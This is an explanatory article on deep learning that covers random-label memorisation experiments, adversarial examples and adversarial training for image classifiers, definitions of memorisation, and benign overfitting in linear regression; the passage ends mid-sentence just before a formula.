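# Generalisation, robustness and memorisation in deep learning

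## Fitting the data, predicting new cases and resisting small changes

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with several layers. A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps, each reducing the error on a few examples, until the outputs match the examples. In image classification, the setting for most research on this subject, an example is a picture with a label such as "dog" or "aeroplane".

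Many trained networks fit their training examples and predict the labels of new pictures very well, but are very bad at keeping their predictions the same when someone alters a picture slightly. They even fit mislabelled training pictures, which statisticians used to treat as a sign that predictions on new pictures would be poor.

Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of values in one input and p the number of parameters. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Each training example is a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) of an input and a label. Let f be the classifier, the function from inputs to labels that training produces, and f* the true labelling. Real datasets contain labelling mistakes, so yᵢ differs from f*(xᵢ) at some rate η, called the label-noise rate.

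The training error is the share of training examples on which f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ. The test error is the probability that f(x) ≠ f*(x) for a new input x from the same distribution as the training inputs, and researchers estimate it on a test set kept out of training. Generalisation is accuracy on such new inputs. Many papers use "generalisation error" for the gap between test error and training error, which equals the test error when the training error is zero. A classifier interpolates when its training error is zero, which means it fits even the wrong labels. A network is overparameterised when p is much larger than n.

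### The random-label experiment

Classical learning theory ties generalisation to capacity, meaning the range of labellings that a class of functions can fit. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points can pass through every point, but it often swings wildly between them. On this view, a model that can fit anything is not guaranteed to predict new cases well.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) checked whether successful image classifiers were models of that kind. They replaced every training label with one drawn at random and retrained the same networks with the same settings. A picture of a dog might be labelled "aeroplane" throughout training. No rule connects such labels to the pictures, so a network can only get them right by storing them in some form.

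They used two standard datasets. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures in 10 classes. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training pictures and 50,000 test pictures in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR10 they trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks and so apply the same small filters across the whole picture. They also trained two multilayer perceptrons, which lack that structure. Each network had between 24 and 35 parameters per training picture. The table gives accuracies in per cent, without any explicit regularisation (techniques that discourage complicated fits).

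| Network on CIFAR10 | Parameters p | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

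The results in the last column match the 10% expected from guessing. The training columns are more surprising. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones, and the settings didn't need retuning. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, and still fitted 91.18% with two common regularisers, dropout and weight decay, switched on.

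On ImageNet with true labels, test accuracy was 77.84% with all the regularisers and 59.80% with none. Even the lower figure is far above the 0.1% that guessing would give, so the regularisers can't be the main reason that the network generalises.

The experiment also included training sets in which only some of the labels were random. The networks fitted all of these perfectly, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. At moderate noise levels, therefore, a single network had both learned the real pattern and fitted the random labels.

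A small theorem in the same paper shows how little it takes to fit arbitrary labels. For any n distinct inputs in d dimensions, a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any n outputs. The proof is a construction:

- Choose a direction along which the n inputs all have different positions, and sort them by position. This uses d weights.
- Give each input its own hidden unit, which outputs zero up to a threshold just before that input's position and rises steadily after it. The thresholds use n weights.
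- Go through the inputs in order and set the output weight of each unit so that its own input comes out right. Units that belong to later inputs output zero on all earlier ones, so no step spoils the work already done. This uses the last n weights.

For CIFAR10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels as in the experiment, 2n + d is 102,352. The small Inception network had about 16 times as many parameters. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, but in the experiment ordinary training found them.

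Why did this make memorisation a puzzle? One standard measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is the average degree to which the best function in a class can match random ±1 labels:

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{H}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big(\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)\big)\Big]$$

Here ℋ is the class of functions and each σᵢ is a fair coin flip between −1 and +1. If the networks in ℋ can fit any labels, the value is about 1, its maximum, and the resulting bound on test error is trivial. The same network scored 85.75% on new pictures after one training run and 9.78% after another, so capacity alone can't explain the difference. The theorems still hold. As the essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* notes, the experiment shows only that their guarantees are looser than they could be.

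Researchers disagree about how deep the puzzle goes. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the paper, adds a survey of progress but still calls a full mathematical account challenging. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), by contrast, argues that simple linear models reproduce much of the supposedly strange behaviour and that decades-old frameworks can explain it. In the original paper, a kernel method, which amounts to solving one large linear system, fitted the training set of MNIST (handwritten digits) exactly with no regularisation and had a test error of 1.2%. This gives the 2025 paper's view some support, since it shows that the puzzle is at least not confined to deep networks.

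Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, repeated the experiment with 20 copies of a convolutional network, trained on the same random labels for CIFAR10 but from different random starting weights. By the end of training, the copies agreed almost perfectly on the training pictures. On new pictures they grew more confident and disagreed more with one another, whereas copies trained on true labels disagreed little on either set. Random labels therefore determine the network's outputs on the training pictures, but its outputs on new pictures depend on the starting weights.

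Attri and Guth also found that larger training sets needed fewer passes. The number of passes to reach 95% training accuracy followed a + b/n, where n is the number of training examples and a was near 35 for random labels and near 10 for true labels. The decrease is surprising for random labels, since one random label carries no information about another. It is less surprising in terms of the total number of presentations, an + b, which still rises with n. When batch size and learning rate stayed fixed, b was roughly 75,000 for both true and random labels. One reading is that training needs a fixed number of presentations to get started and then a constant number per example, though Attri and Guth do not settle on a mechanism.

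### Small changes to an input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, by a distance of at most the radius ρ, so that the model gets it wrong. Common measures of this distance are the Euclidean distance and the largest change to any single pixel value.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. One of their networks, with two hidden layers of 200 units, had a training error of zero on MNIST and a test error of 1.54%. Changes with an average size of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training pictures to zero. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors. The changes that fool a network are therefore rare,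 and a test set of ordinary pictures is very unlikely to contain examples of them.

Adversarial risk measures this weakness. It is the probability that a new input has a point within distance ρ on which the classifier is wrong:

$$R_{\rho}(f) = \Pr_{x}\big[\,\text{there is a } z \text{ with } \lVert z - x\rVert \le \rho \text{ and } f(z) \ne f^*(z)\,\big]$$

With ρ = 0 this is the test error. Other definitions are in use, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort them by what each compares with f(z). The formula above compares f(z) with the true label of the altered input z. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, compare it with f*(x), the true label of the original input. The two definitions agree when a change of size ρ is too small to alter the true label, as is usually assumed for pictures,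 but they differ near a real boundary between classes.

Smoothness gives some protection. The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input:

$$L = \sup_{x \ne x'} \frac{\lVert g(x) - g(x')\rVert}{\lVert x - x'\rVert}$$

Suppose a network classifies an input x by the sign of a score g(x), and g has Lipschitz constant L. Changing x by an amount r then changes the score by at most Lr, so if the score at x is m, no change smaller than |m|/L can flip the decision. A small L therefore rules out adversarial examples close to inputs that the network classifies confidently and correctly, but, as Szegedy and colleagues stress, a large L does not show whether such examples exist. They bounded the constant of each of AlexNet's eight weighted layers, and the product of their bounds is close to 800,000, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

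The main defence is adversarial training, which means training on the worst perturbation of each example that an attack can find within radius ρ. An early version by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a cheap one-step attack that moves every pixel by ρ in whichever direction increases the loss. On MNIST, with ρ = 0.25, it cut one type of network's error under that same attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

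$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} \ell(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the list of p weights, δ the perturbation and ℓ the loss, a number that is large when the network is confidently wrong. In practice an average over the n training examples replaces the expectation. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by taking several small steps in directions that increase the loss, moving the input back inside the radius whenever a step took it outside. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the resulting perturbed inputs.

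Their CIFAR10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 45.8% under their strongest direct attack, which could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. Ordinary training of the same architecture gave 95.2% on unaltered pictures. Results have since improved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models published up to 2024. The most robust CIFAR10 model for the same limit on pixel changes reaches 93.6% on unaltered pictures and 75.28% under attack, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on unaltered pictures. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. Across all the CIFAR10 models for this limit, accuracy on unaltered pictures averages 12.0 points below the best ordinary model and 7.6 points below an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. Accuracy under attack can also overstate robustness, because an attack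 may miss adversarial examples that exist.

### Three properties on a line

A toy example shows how much training error, test error and adversarial risk can differ. The inputs are uniform on the interval [0, 1], with one true label below 1/2 and the other above it. Of n = 100 training points drawn from this distribution, 10 have their labels flipped, so η = 0.1. The classifier gives the true label everywhere except at the 10 flipped points, where it gives the flipped label. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier of this kind.

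Its training error and test error, the two usual measures, are both zero, because it matches all 100 training labels, right and wrong, and a new input has probability zero of landing exactly on one of 10 points.

For the adversarial risk, set ρ = 0.01. An input is at risk if a flipped point lies within 0.01 of it on either side, that is, in a window of length 0.02. A single flipped point, placed uniformly at random, misses that window with probability 0.98. With k flipped points, placed independently, all of them miss with probability 0.98ᵏ. The expected adversarial risk is therefore

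$$R_{0.01} = 1 - 0.98^{k}$$

For k = 10 this is 1 − 0.817, or about 18%. With 1,000 training points and the same noise rate, k = 100 points are flipped and the risk is 1 − 0.133, or about 87%. (Inputs close to 0 or 1 have a shorter window, which lowers these figures by at most 0.2 percentage points.) Ten times as much data of the same quality leaves the training and test errors at zero but makes most inputs vulnerable. In general the risk is 1 − (1 − 2ρ)^(ηn), which tends to 1 as n grows, however small ρ is.

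Inputs close to 1/2 don't count here unless they are near a flipped point, because the classifier is right on both sides of the boundary. These inputs would all count under Paleka and Sanyal's definition, and the figure for 10 flipped points would be about 20%.

On the same 100 points, the true rule, which does not fit the flipped labels, has a training error of 10% and a test error and adversarial risk of zero. A lookup table that stores all 100 training labels and returns "below 1/2" for everything else has a training error of zero and a test error of 50%. So a classifier with zero training error can predict perfectly or no better than guessing, and one that predicts perfectly can have an adversarial risk of zero or 18%.

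Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples for real networks might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, and yet lie close to virtually every test case, much as there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any number. The flipped points are a finite version of this. But the toy example makes attacks easier than they would be in higher dimensions. Each flipped point on a line makes 2% of all inputs vulnerable, while in a d-dimensional cube, with ρ limiting the change to each coordinate, the share is 0.02ᵈ. Separate theorems and measurements are needed to establish whether wrong labels do comparable damage among real images.

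### The questions that follow

A model can memorise its training data and still predict new cases well. The classifier on the line interpolates and predicts perfectly, but it is a hand-built example, and the regions where it errs have zero width. A network computes a continuous score before it picks a class, so its errors must have some width. *Deep lifts* (2026) proves that networks can generalise even when they have to interpolate corrupted labels, using narrow, localised spikes to fit the corruptions. Whether they do depends on the conditions, since the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on partly random labels lost accuracy on new cases.

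Good prediction on the line does not require memorisation, because the true rule is a single threshold and every exception is a mistake. Real data also contain correct exceptions. A penguin, for example, is unlike most other birds, so a model that does not memorise unusual training examples may misclassify new penguins.

Memorisation may also reduce robustness. In the example on the line, all of the adversarial risk comes from fitting wrong labels. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) examines whether interpolation is one source of deep networks' fragility. It cites an earlier result for linear regression, in which the interpolating solution with the smallest weights has a higher adversarial risk than regularised solutions. Whether memorisation makes deep networks less robust depends on what counts as memorising, because fitting a wrong label may affect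 robustness differently from depending on a rare but correct example.

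## What it means for a network to memorise

*Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists seven definitions of "memorisation" and notes that many papers use the word to mean "learning" or "fitting". The three definitions that matter most for accuracy and robustness concern whether a network fits an example, whether its prediction depends on having trained on that example, and whether its weights reveal that the example was in the training set.

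### Interpolation and the capacity to fit noise

The simplest definition of memorisation is interpolation, or zero training error. A closely related definition is the capacity to interpolate any labels at all, which Zhang and colleagues demonstrated with random labels. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a working definition of memorisation as whatever networks do when they train on noise.

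Interpolation, meaning zero training error, is easy to check, but it doesn't show how a network fits its examples. The network may label a training picture "dog" because the picture resembles hundreds of other pictures of dogs, or because training stored something about that one picture.

### Label memorisation

Label memorisation tells these two cases apart by comparing training with and without the example. Let S be the training set, S∖i the same set without example i, and A the training procedure, which is random because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary. The definition, which Wei and colleagues credit to Vitaly Feldman, is

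$$\mathrm{mem}_i = \Pr_{f \sim A(S)}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big] - \Pr_{f \sim A(S \setminus i)}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

The value is near 1 if the network almost always gets the example's label right after training on it and almost never without it. It is 0 if training on the example makes no difference. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, describe it as how much an example influences the network's prediction for that same example. Measuring it exactly would take extra training runs for every example, so researchers estimate it from networks trained on random subsets of the data.

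The average of these values is a familiar quantity. The first probability averages to the training accuracy. In the second, the left-out example is simply a new example for a network trained on the other n − 1, so this probability averages to the accuracy on new examples. Over random draws of the training set, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{mem}_i\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{training accuracy, } n \text{ examples}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{accuracy on new examples, } n-1 \text{ examples}\big]$$

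Both accuracies count a prediction as right if it matches the recorded label, even where that label is a mistake.

When a network interpolates, its average memorisation value is roughly one minus its test accuracy, and no value can be negative. The average for Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network on CIFAR10 is about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. With true labels, then, at most about 29% of the examples could have had a value above one half, so the network fitted most of its examples without memorising their labels in this sense.

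Some older work defined memorisation as the gap between training and test performance. Usynin and colleagues reject that definition, partly because the gap is a single number for the whole training set and cannot show which examples a network has memorised.

### Membership information

The third definition concerns what the trained weights reveal about which examples were in the training set. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, measure this with conditional mutual information (CMI), a quantity that Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou introduced. Draw n pairs of examples from the data distribution, and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which of the two goes into the training set. Then train, and ask how much the weights θ reveal about the coin tosses U to someone who already knows all the pairs Z:

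$$\mathrm{CMI} = I(\theta;\, U \mid Z)$$

Here I is the mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about U from learning θ. Each toss contributes at most one bit, so the total lies between 0 and n bits. Without the pairs, a single stored picture could account for many bits, and the total would not show how many examples the weights had retained.

The weights could hold a large total amount of information about the training set but too little about each example to identify any of them. Attias and colleagues therefore add a recall game, in which an adversary who knows the weights and the data distribution receives either a training example or a fresh one and has to say which it is. The adversary is ξ-sound if the probability that it wrongly calls at least one of n fresh examples a training example is at most ξ. It certifies the recall of m examples if, with at least constant probability,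 it recognises m or more of the n training examples.

Soundness is hard to satisfy. Suppose the adversary answers "training example" whenever the network predicts the recorded label. When the small Inception network is trained on true labels, this strategy identifies every training example but also mistakes about 86% of fresh examples for training examples. On an even mix of the two, it is right 57% of the time, compared with 95% when the network is trained on random labels.

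Attias and colleagues prove that in some problems every accurate learner reveals much of its training set. In their construction, each example is a vector z with d coordinates of ±1/√d. The learner chooses a vector θ of length at most 1, and the loss is −⟨θ, z⟩, so the best θ points along the mean of the distribution. Suppose a learner trains on n examples, with n on the order of log(1/δ)/ε², and comes within ε of the best possible loss except with probability δ < ε. If d is at least of order n² log(n/ξ), then for any such learner there is a distribution on which a ξ-sound adversary can recall on the order of 1/ε² examples, which is a constant fraction of the training set up to logarithmic factors. Because the learner has to estimate the mean from its sample, θ tends to overlap more with the training vectors than with fresh ones. In so many dimensions, the overlap with a fresh vector varies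 very little, so the adversary can use the difference to identify training vectors.

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) show in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* that the result depends on its assumptions. They project θ at random onto on the order of log n dimensions, add noise and project back. For the same problem, this changes the average gap between training loss and loss on new examples by an amount that shrinks as fast as any chosen power of 1/n. Yet any adversary is then at least as likely to make a false accusation as to recall a constant fraction of the training set. The earlier theorem doesn't apply to the compressed vector because it requires a vector of bounded length, and the compressed vector's length grows with n. Both results concern convex problems, so neither settles how much a deep network has to reveal.

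Low membership information (CMI) guarantees a small expected gap between training and test loss. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most √(2·CMI/n), where n is the number of training examples and CMI is in natural units (one bit is about 0.69). The gap can still be small when CMI is high.

### Four cases

The table shows how the definitions apply to three kinds of training example in an interpolating network, and to a classifier that gives each new input the label of its nearest training example.

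| Case | Fitted? | Label memorisation | Does the model reveal membership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | Yes | Near 1 | Yes, through the predicted label |
| Rare image, correct label | Yes | High if the other examples suggest a wrong label | Usually, through the predicted label |
| Typical image with many near-copies | Yes | Near 0 | Only if the weights retain finer details |
| Any example in a nearest-neighbour classifier | Yes | 1 if the nearest other example has a different label, otherwise 0 | Yes, always |

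All three definitions agree on the mislabelled image. If a picture of a dog is labelled "aeroplane", the other training pictures suggest "dog", so the network gives the wrong label only because it trained on that picture.

A rare image can score the same on these measures as a mislabelled one. If networks trained without a certain picture of a penguin recognise it in 20% of runs, and networks trained with it always do, its label memorisation is 0.8. Usynin and colleagues stress that useful examples of rare kinds are statistically indistinguishable from mislabelled ones at training time. A high value therefore doesn't show whether memorising the example will help or hurt.

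The near-copies show how fitting differs from label memorisation. If one is missing from the training set, the network still learns the same label from the rest. Each therefore has a label memorisation value near 0, even if the network has stored every one of them in detail.

Arpit and colleagues treat nearest-neighbour methods as the prototype of a memorisation algorithm because they simply store the training set. A nearest-neighbour classifier can fit any labels, as long as no two inputs are identical, and anyone who inspects it can read off all n examples. But if an example's nearest neighbour among the other training examples has the same label, the example's label memorisation is exactly 0. The classifier still stores the example, but label memorisation measures only whether the correct prediction depends on having it in the training set.

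### Patterns before noise

Arpit and colleagues compared how networks fit real data with how they fit noise, using perceptrons with two layers of 4,096 units on MNIST and small convolutional networks on CIFAR10. They replaced labels with random ones in some training sets and replaced the pictures with random noise in others.

"A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks" describes training a multilayer perceptron 100 times, each time for a single pass through the data, with different starting weights and orderings. On real data, the networks got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When noise replaced the images, the examples differed in how often the networks got them right by no more than expected from chance. If the networks were only storing examples, all examples should be about equally hard to learn, so the variation in real data suggests that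 the networks were using patterns that some examples fit better than others.

They also trained networks on data with 20% to 80% noise. When the noise was in the labels, accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, and then fell as they fitted the wrong labels. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, slowed the fitting of random labels without much loss of accuracy on real data, especially when combined with adversarial training.

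Fitting the noise also made predictions less stable. For each network, Arpit and colleagues searched for changes to held-out pictures, of at most 0.3 per pixel value on a scale of 255, that would alter its prediction. The share of pictures with such a change rose sharply as the network moved from fitting real labels to fitting noise. This is early evidence of a link between memorisation and fragility. The measure is not quite adversarial risk, because it counts any change of prediction, even where the original prediction was wrong.

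The effect of dataset size is less clear. In one experiment, a network trained on noise instead of images needed many more passes over larger training sets to reach 100% training accuracy. Attri and Guth found the opposite when they trained on random labels to 95% accuracy. The two experiments differ in the type of noise, the network and the stopping point, and any of these might explain the disagreement.

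### Where networks fit the noise

Zhang and colleagues did not use data augmentation in their random-label experiments. Augmentation randomly alters each training picture, for instance by cropping or flipping it, every time the network trains on it. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) ran random-label experiments with augmentation in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*.

In one experiment, researchers trained a convolutional network, ResNet18, with a small perceptron on top, on CIFAR10 pictures, each with a random label. To test what the convolutional part had learned, they classified each test picture by the true labels of the 20 training pictures whose internal representations were most similar to its own. All the trained networks in the table fitted their training labels perfectly.

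| Training of the network | Accuracy of the nearest-neighbour test (%) |
|---|---|
| None (random starting weights) | 40.6 |
| Random labels | 12.4 |
| Random labels with augmentation | 76.2 |
| True labels | 83.6 |
| True labels with augmentation | 91.3 |

Fitting random labels without augmentation destroyed useful structure that was present even at random starting weights, whereas fitting them with augmentation created a lot of it. Only the perceptron at the end of the network fitted the random labels, and accuracy on true labels collapsed there. The experiment used true labels only for testing, so the network had not learned the names of the classes, but its representation separated the classes.

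Anagnostidis and colleagues explain this by capacity. Augmentation greatly increases the number of distinct inputs. When they gave every altered copy its own random label, the network could not fit the data within 5,000 passes once there were enough copies. If all copies of a picture share one label, however, the network can represent them alike, and its last layers need to store only one label per picture.

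Another experiment also suggests that similar copies matter. In it, 50 different pictures of the same true class replaced the altered copies of each of 1,000 pictures. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation of 1,000 pictures. It is still an open question why treating copies alike should also group different pictures of the same class.

Useful structure can survive without augmentation if only some of the labels are wrong. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained several kinds of network with between 20% and 100% of labels redrawn at random. At each layer, they found the main directions of the network's internal outputs for the training pictures with each label, then assigned each test picture to the class whose directions it matched best. Below 100% corruption, this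 method's accuracy mostly rose with the network's own test accuracy early in training. Later the network's accuracy fell steeply, while the method's accuracy at the best layers usually fell less and settled higher.

Such a method can work with corrupted labels because the correct class can still be the most common one among the pictures that share a label. If there are ten equally common classes and 80% of labels are redrawn at random, 28% of the pictures labelled "dog" still show dogs, while each other class makes up 8%. Directions computed from the whole group can therefore still reflect dogs more than any other class.

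Ketha and Ramaswamy also built a version with a single direction per class, and used those directions to replace the weights of the network's last layer. In most cases this improved test accuracy without further training. ResNet-18 was an exception, and the replacement lowered its accuracy at lower noise levels. When applied to ResNet-18's early layers before any training, the original method sometimes beat the network's best test accuracy. Some of the recovered structure must therefore come from the images and the architecture rather than from learning.

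### Random-label prediction heads

Training on random labels shows what a network can memorise, but not what it memorises when trained normally. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They give each training picture a second, random label and add an extra output layer, or head, that learns to predict this label from the network's internal features. The random labels affect only the head, so the rest of the network trains as usual.

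The ImageNet experiment used a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, and 100,000 random labels, each shared by about 13 pictures. By the end of training, a single-layer head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. Heads attached after the first of the 12 blocks scored close to zero, and accuracy rose with depth. A head on an untrained network also failed, so the result depends on features the network learns in training.

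On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a picture's random-label accuracy had a correlation of only 0.08 with its label memorisation. The random-label scores were not just noise, since repeated estimates correlated at about 0.9. Becker and colleagues point to cases like the near-copies, where two similar pictures can both have low label memorisation even if the network has memorised both.

The head's accuracy is closer to membership information without being equivalent to it. It shows that the features distinguish individual training pictures, but such features might also distinguish pictures the network has never trained on.

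Becker and colleagues then penalised the network's features whenever the head was right. On ImageNet, test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100 it fell, which they attribute to having too few training examples. In support of this, the penalty helped on ImageNet only when they trained on a large part of the dataset. An attack that uses the network's outputs to predict whether an example was in the training set was right 64.27% of the time without the penalty and 62.27% with it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the attack kept most of its advantage over chance.

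Applying the penalty to the last block alone also moved memorisation to earlier blocks. Random-label accuracy fell in the last block but rose in blocks 2 to 6. In a text classifier without the penalty, random-label accuracy peaked at layer 7 of 12, so memorisation is not always concentrated in the last layers.

The penalised ImageNet network was slightly more robust. Its accuracy was 0.9 to 1.5 points higher under three attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale of 255. Under an attack that takes several small steps, for example, it was 18.0% instead of 16.6%. But its accuracy on unaltered pictures was also 1.5 points higher. The result is compatible with a small benefit from reducing memorisation, though better prediction in general could explain most of the gain in robustness.

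### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation, a common component of networks, can affect memorisation under all three definitions. It rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and standard deviation over the current batch of examples, which usually makes training faster. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (Doan, Gu and Alouani, 2026) compared five architectures with and without batch normalisation on four image datasets.

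Networks with batch normalisation fitted more of the deliberately flipped labels, and did so faster, than networks without it. The difference persisted when Doan and colleagues compared networks at equal training budgets or equal test loss. With 10% of labels corrupted, the outputs of networks with batch normalisation on the mislabelled pictures also depended more consistently on whether they had trained on those pictures. This test is close to the one for label memorisation, but compares whole output distributions instead of correct predictions. A membership attack was also more successful against the networks with batch normalisation, by around 5% on CIFAR10 with corrupted labels.

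Their explanation concerns the ratio γ/σ, where γ is a scale that the layer learns and σ is the standard deviation over the batch. They prove for a simplified model that batch normalisation multiplies the growth of an outlying example's score in favour of its label by (γ/σ)²κ² at each step, where κ is a geometric factor between 0 and 1. Examples that the network has not yet fitted increase γ, while the typical majority determines σ. In trained networks γ/σ was often above 1, but batch normalisation amplifies the growth only if γ/σ exceeds 1/κ.

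Doan and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which batch normalisation made networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Batch normalisation may therefore increase both memorisation and fragility, but this does not show that one causes the other.

### The definitions behind claims about accuracy and robustness

Theorems on benign overfitting concern interpolation of noisy labels, as do the claims that fitting wrong labels creates adversarial examples and that a smooth fit of noisy data needs many parameters. Some of these results need only a training error below the noise level. The claim that memorising rare examples improves accuracy concerns label memorisation. So do claims about rare examples in adversarial training, where fitting an example means fitting its worst perturbation within radius ρ. For language models and image generators, researchers often look for training text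 or pictures in the output, which is closest to membership information.

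## When fitting noise does not spoil accuracy

Statistics textbooks have long presented interpolation as a mistake. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, quote one that calls interpolating fits "unlikely to predict future data well at all". The reasoning is easiest to follow in regression, where labels are numbers and most of the theorems apply. Suppose each label is yᵢ = f\*(xᵢ) + ξᵢ, where the noise ξᵢ has mean zero and variance σ². This variance takes the place of the noise rate η. For a fitted function f̂, the excess risk is the average of (f̂(x) − f\*(x))² over new inputs x, and it has two parts:

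$$\text{excess risk} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

The bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions over many redraws of the noise. The variance measures how much the predictions change between redraws. A method that averages many labels has a low variance because the noise mostly cancels. An interpolating method can't average out the noise at the training inputs, where its prediction is the noisy label itself and its squared error is σ² on average.

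A new input almost never coincides with a training input, so the harm from fitting noise depends on how far each error spreads beyond its training point. In benign overfitting the errors do not spread far. The old expectation that fitting noise spoils accuracy amounts to assuming that each error affects predictions a long way from its training point.

### Hiding noise in weak directions

In linear regression the prediction is ⟨θ, x⟩, with one weight for each input value, so p = d. If p is larger than n, infinitely many choices of θ fit the training data exactly. Gradient descent started from zero reaches the shortest of them, the minimum-norm interpolator. With the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y, it is

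$$\hat\theta = X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}y$$

Take n = 1,000 examples. Each input has one strong coordinate with variance 1, and the true label is θ₁ times that coordinate. It also has 100,000 weak coordinates, each with variance 0.0001, which have nothing to do with the label. All the coordinates are independent. The minimum-norm interpolator then works as follows:

- The weak coordinates of one example form a vector of squared length about 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10. The inner product of two such vectors from different examples is typically only about 0.03, so they are nearly at right angles.
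- As a result, XXᵀ is close to what the strong coordinate alone would give, plus 10 times the identity matrix. This has the same effect on the strong weight as a penalty on large weights, and shrinks it to about 1,000/1,010 of θ₁.
- The strong weight leaves a remainder on each training example, which is mostly the noise ξᵢ. To fit it, the interpolator adds ξᵢ/10 times the weak vector of example i to its weak weights. On example i itself, this contributes ξᵢ/10 × 10 = ξᵢ.
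- On a new input, the same term contributes only about 0.003 ξᵢ. The 1,000 terms have random signs, so together they come to about 0.1σ.

The stored noise therefore adds about 0.01σ² to the excess risk. Noise in the strong weight adds another 0.001σ², and the shrinkage adds about 0.0001θ₁². The interpolator fits every noisy label and still predicts almost as well as the true rule.

The example shows that a model can interpolate noisy data and still be accurate, but storing the noise brings no benefit. Ordinary least squares on the strong coordinate alone would have an excess risk of about 0.001σ², roughly a tenth of the interpolator's.

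Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, call the shrinkage in the second step self-induced regularisation. The shrinkage comes from the weak coordinates of the data rather than from a penalty added to the training objective.

### The effective ranks and the risk bound

The general theorem needs a way to count weak directions that are not all equally weak. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks:

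$$r_k = \frac{\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\dots}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{(\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\dots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\dots}$$

(This R is not the adversarial risk.) Both ranks equal the number of directions after the first k if those directions have equal variance, and are much smaller if a few of them account for most of the variance. In the example, r₁ = R₁ = 100,000.

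Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant. The first k\* directions are strong enough for the data to estimate them, and the rest absorb noise. The theorem assumes that the inputs and labels have mean zero, that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent coordinates without heavy tails, and that the true rule is linear. For Gaussian noise, and as long as k\* is less than a certain fraction of n, the excess risk is at most

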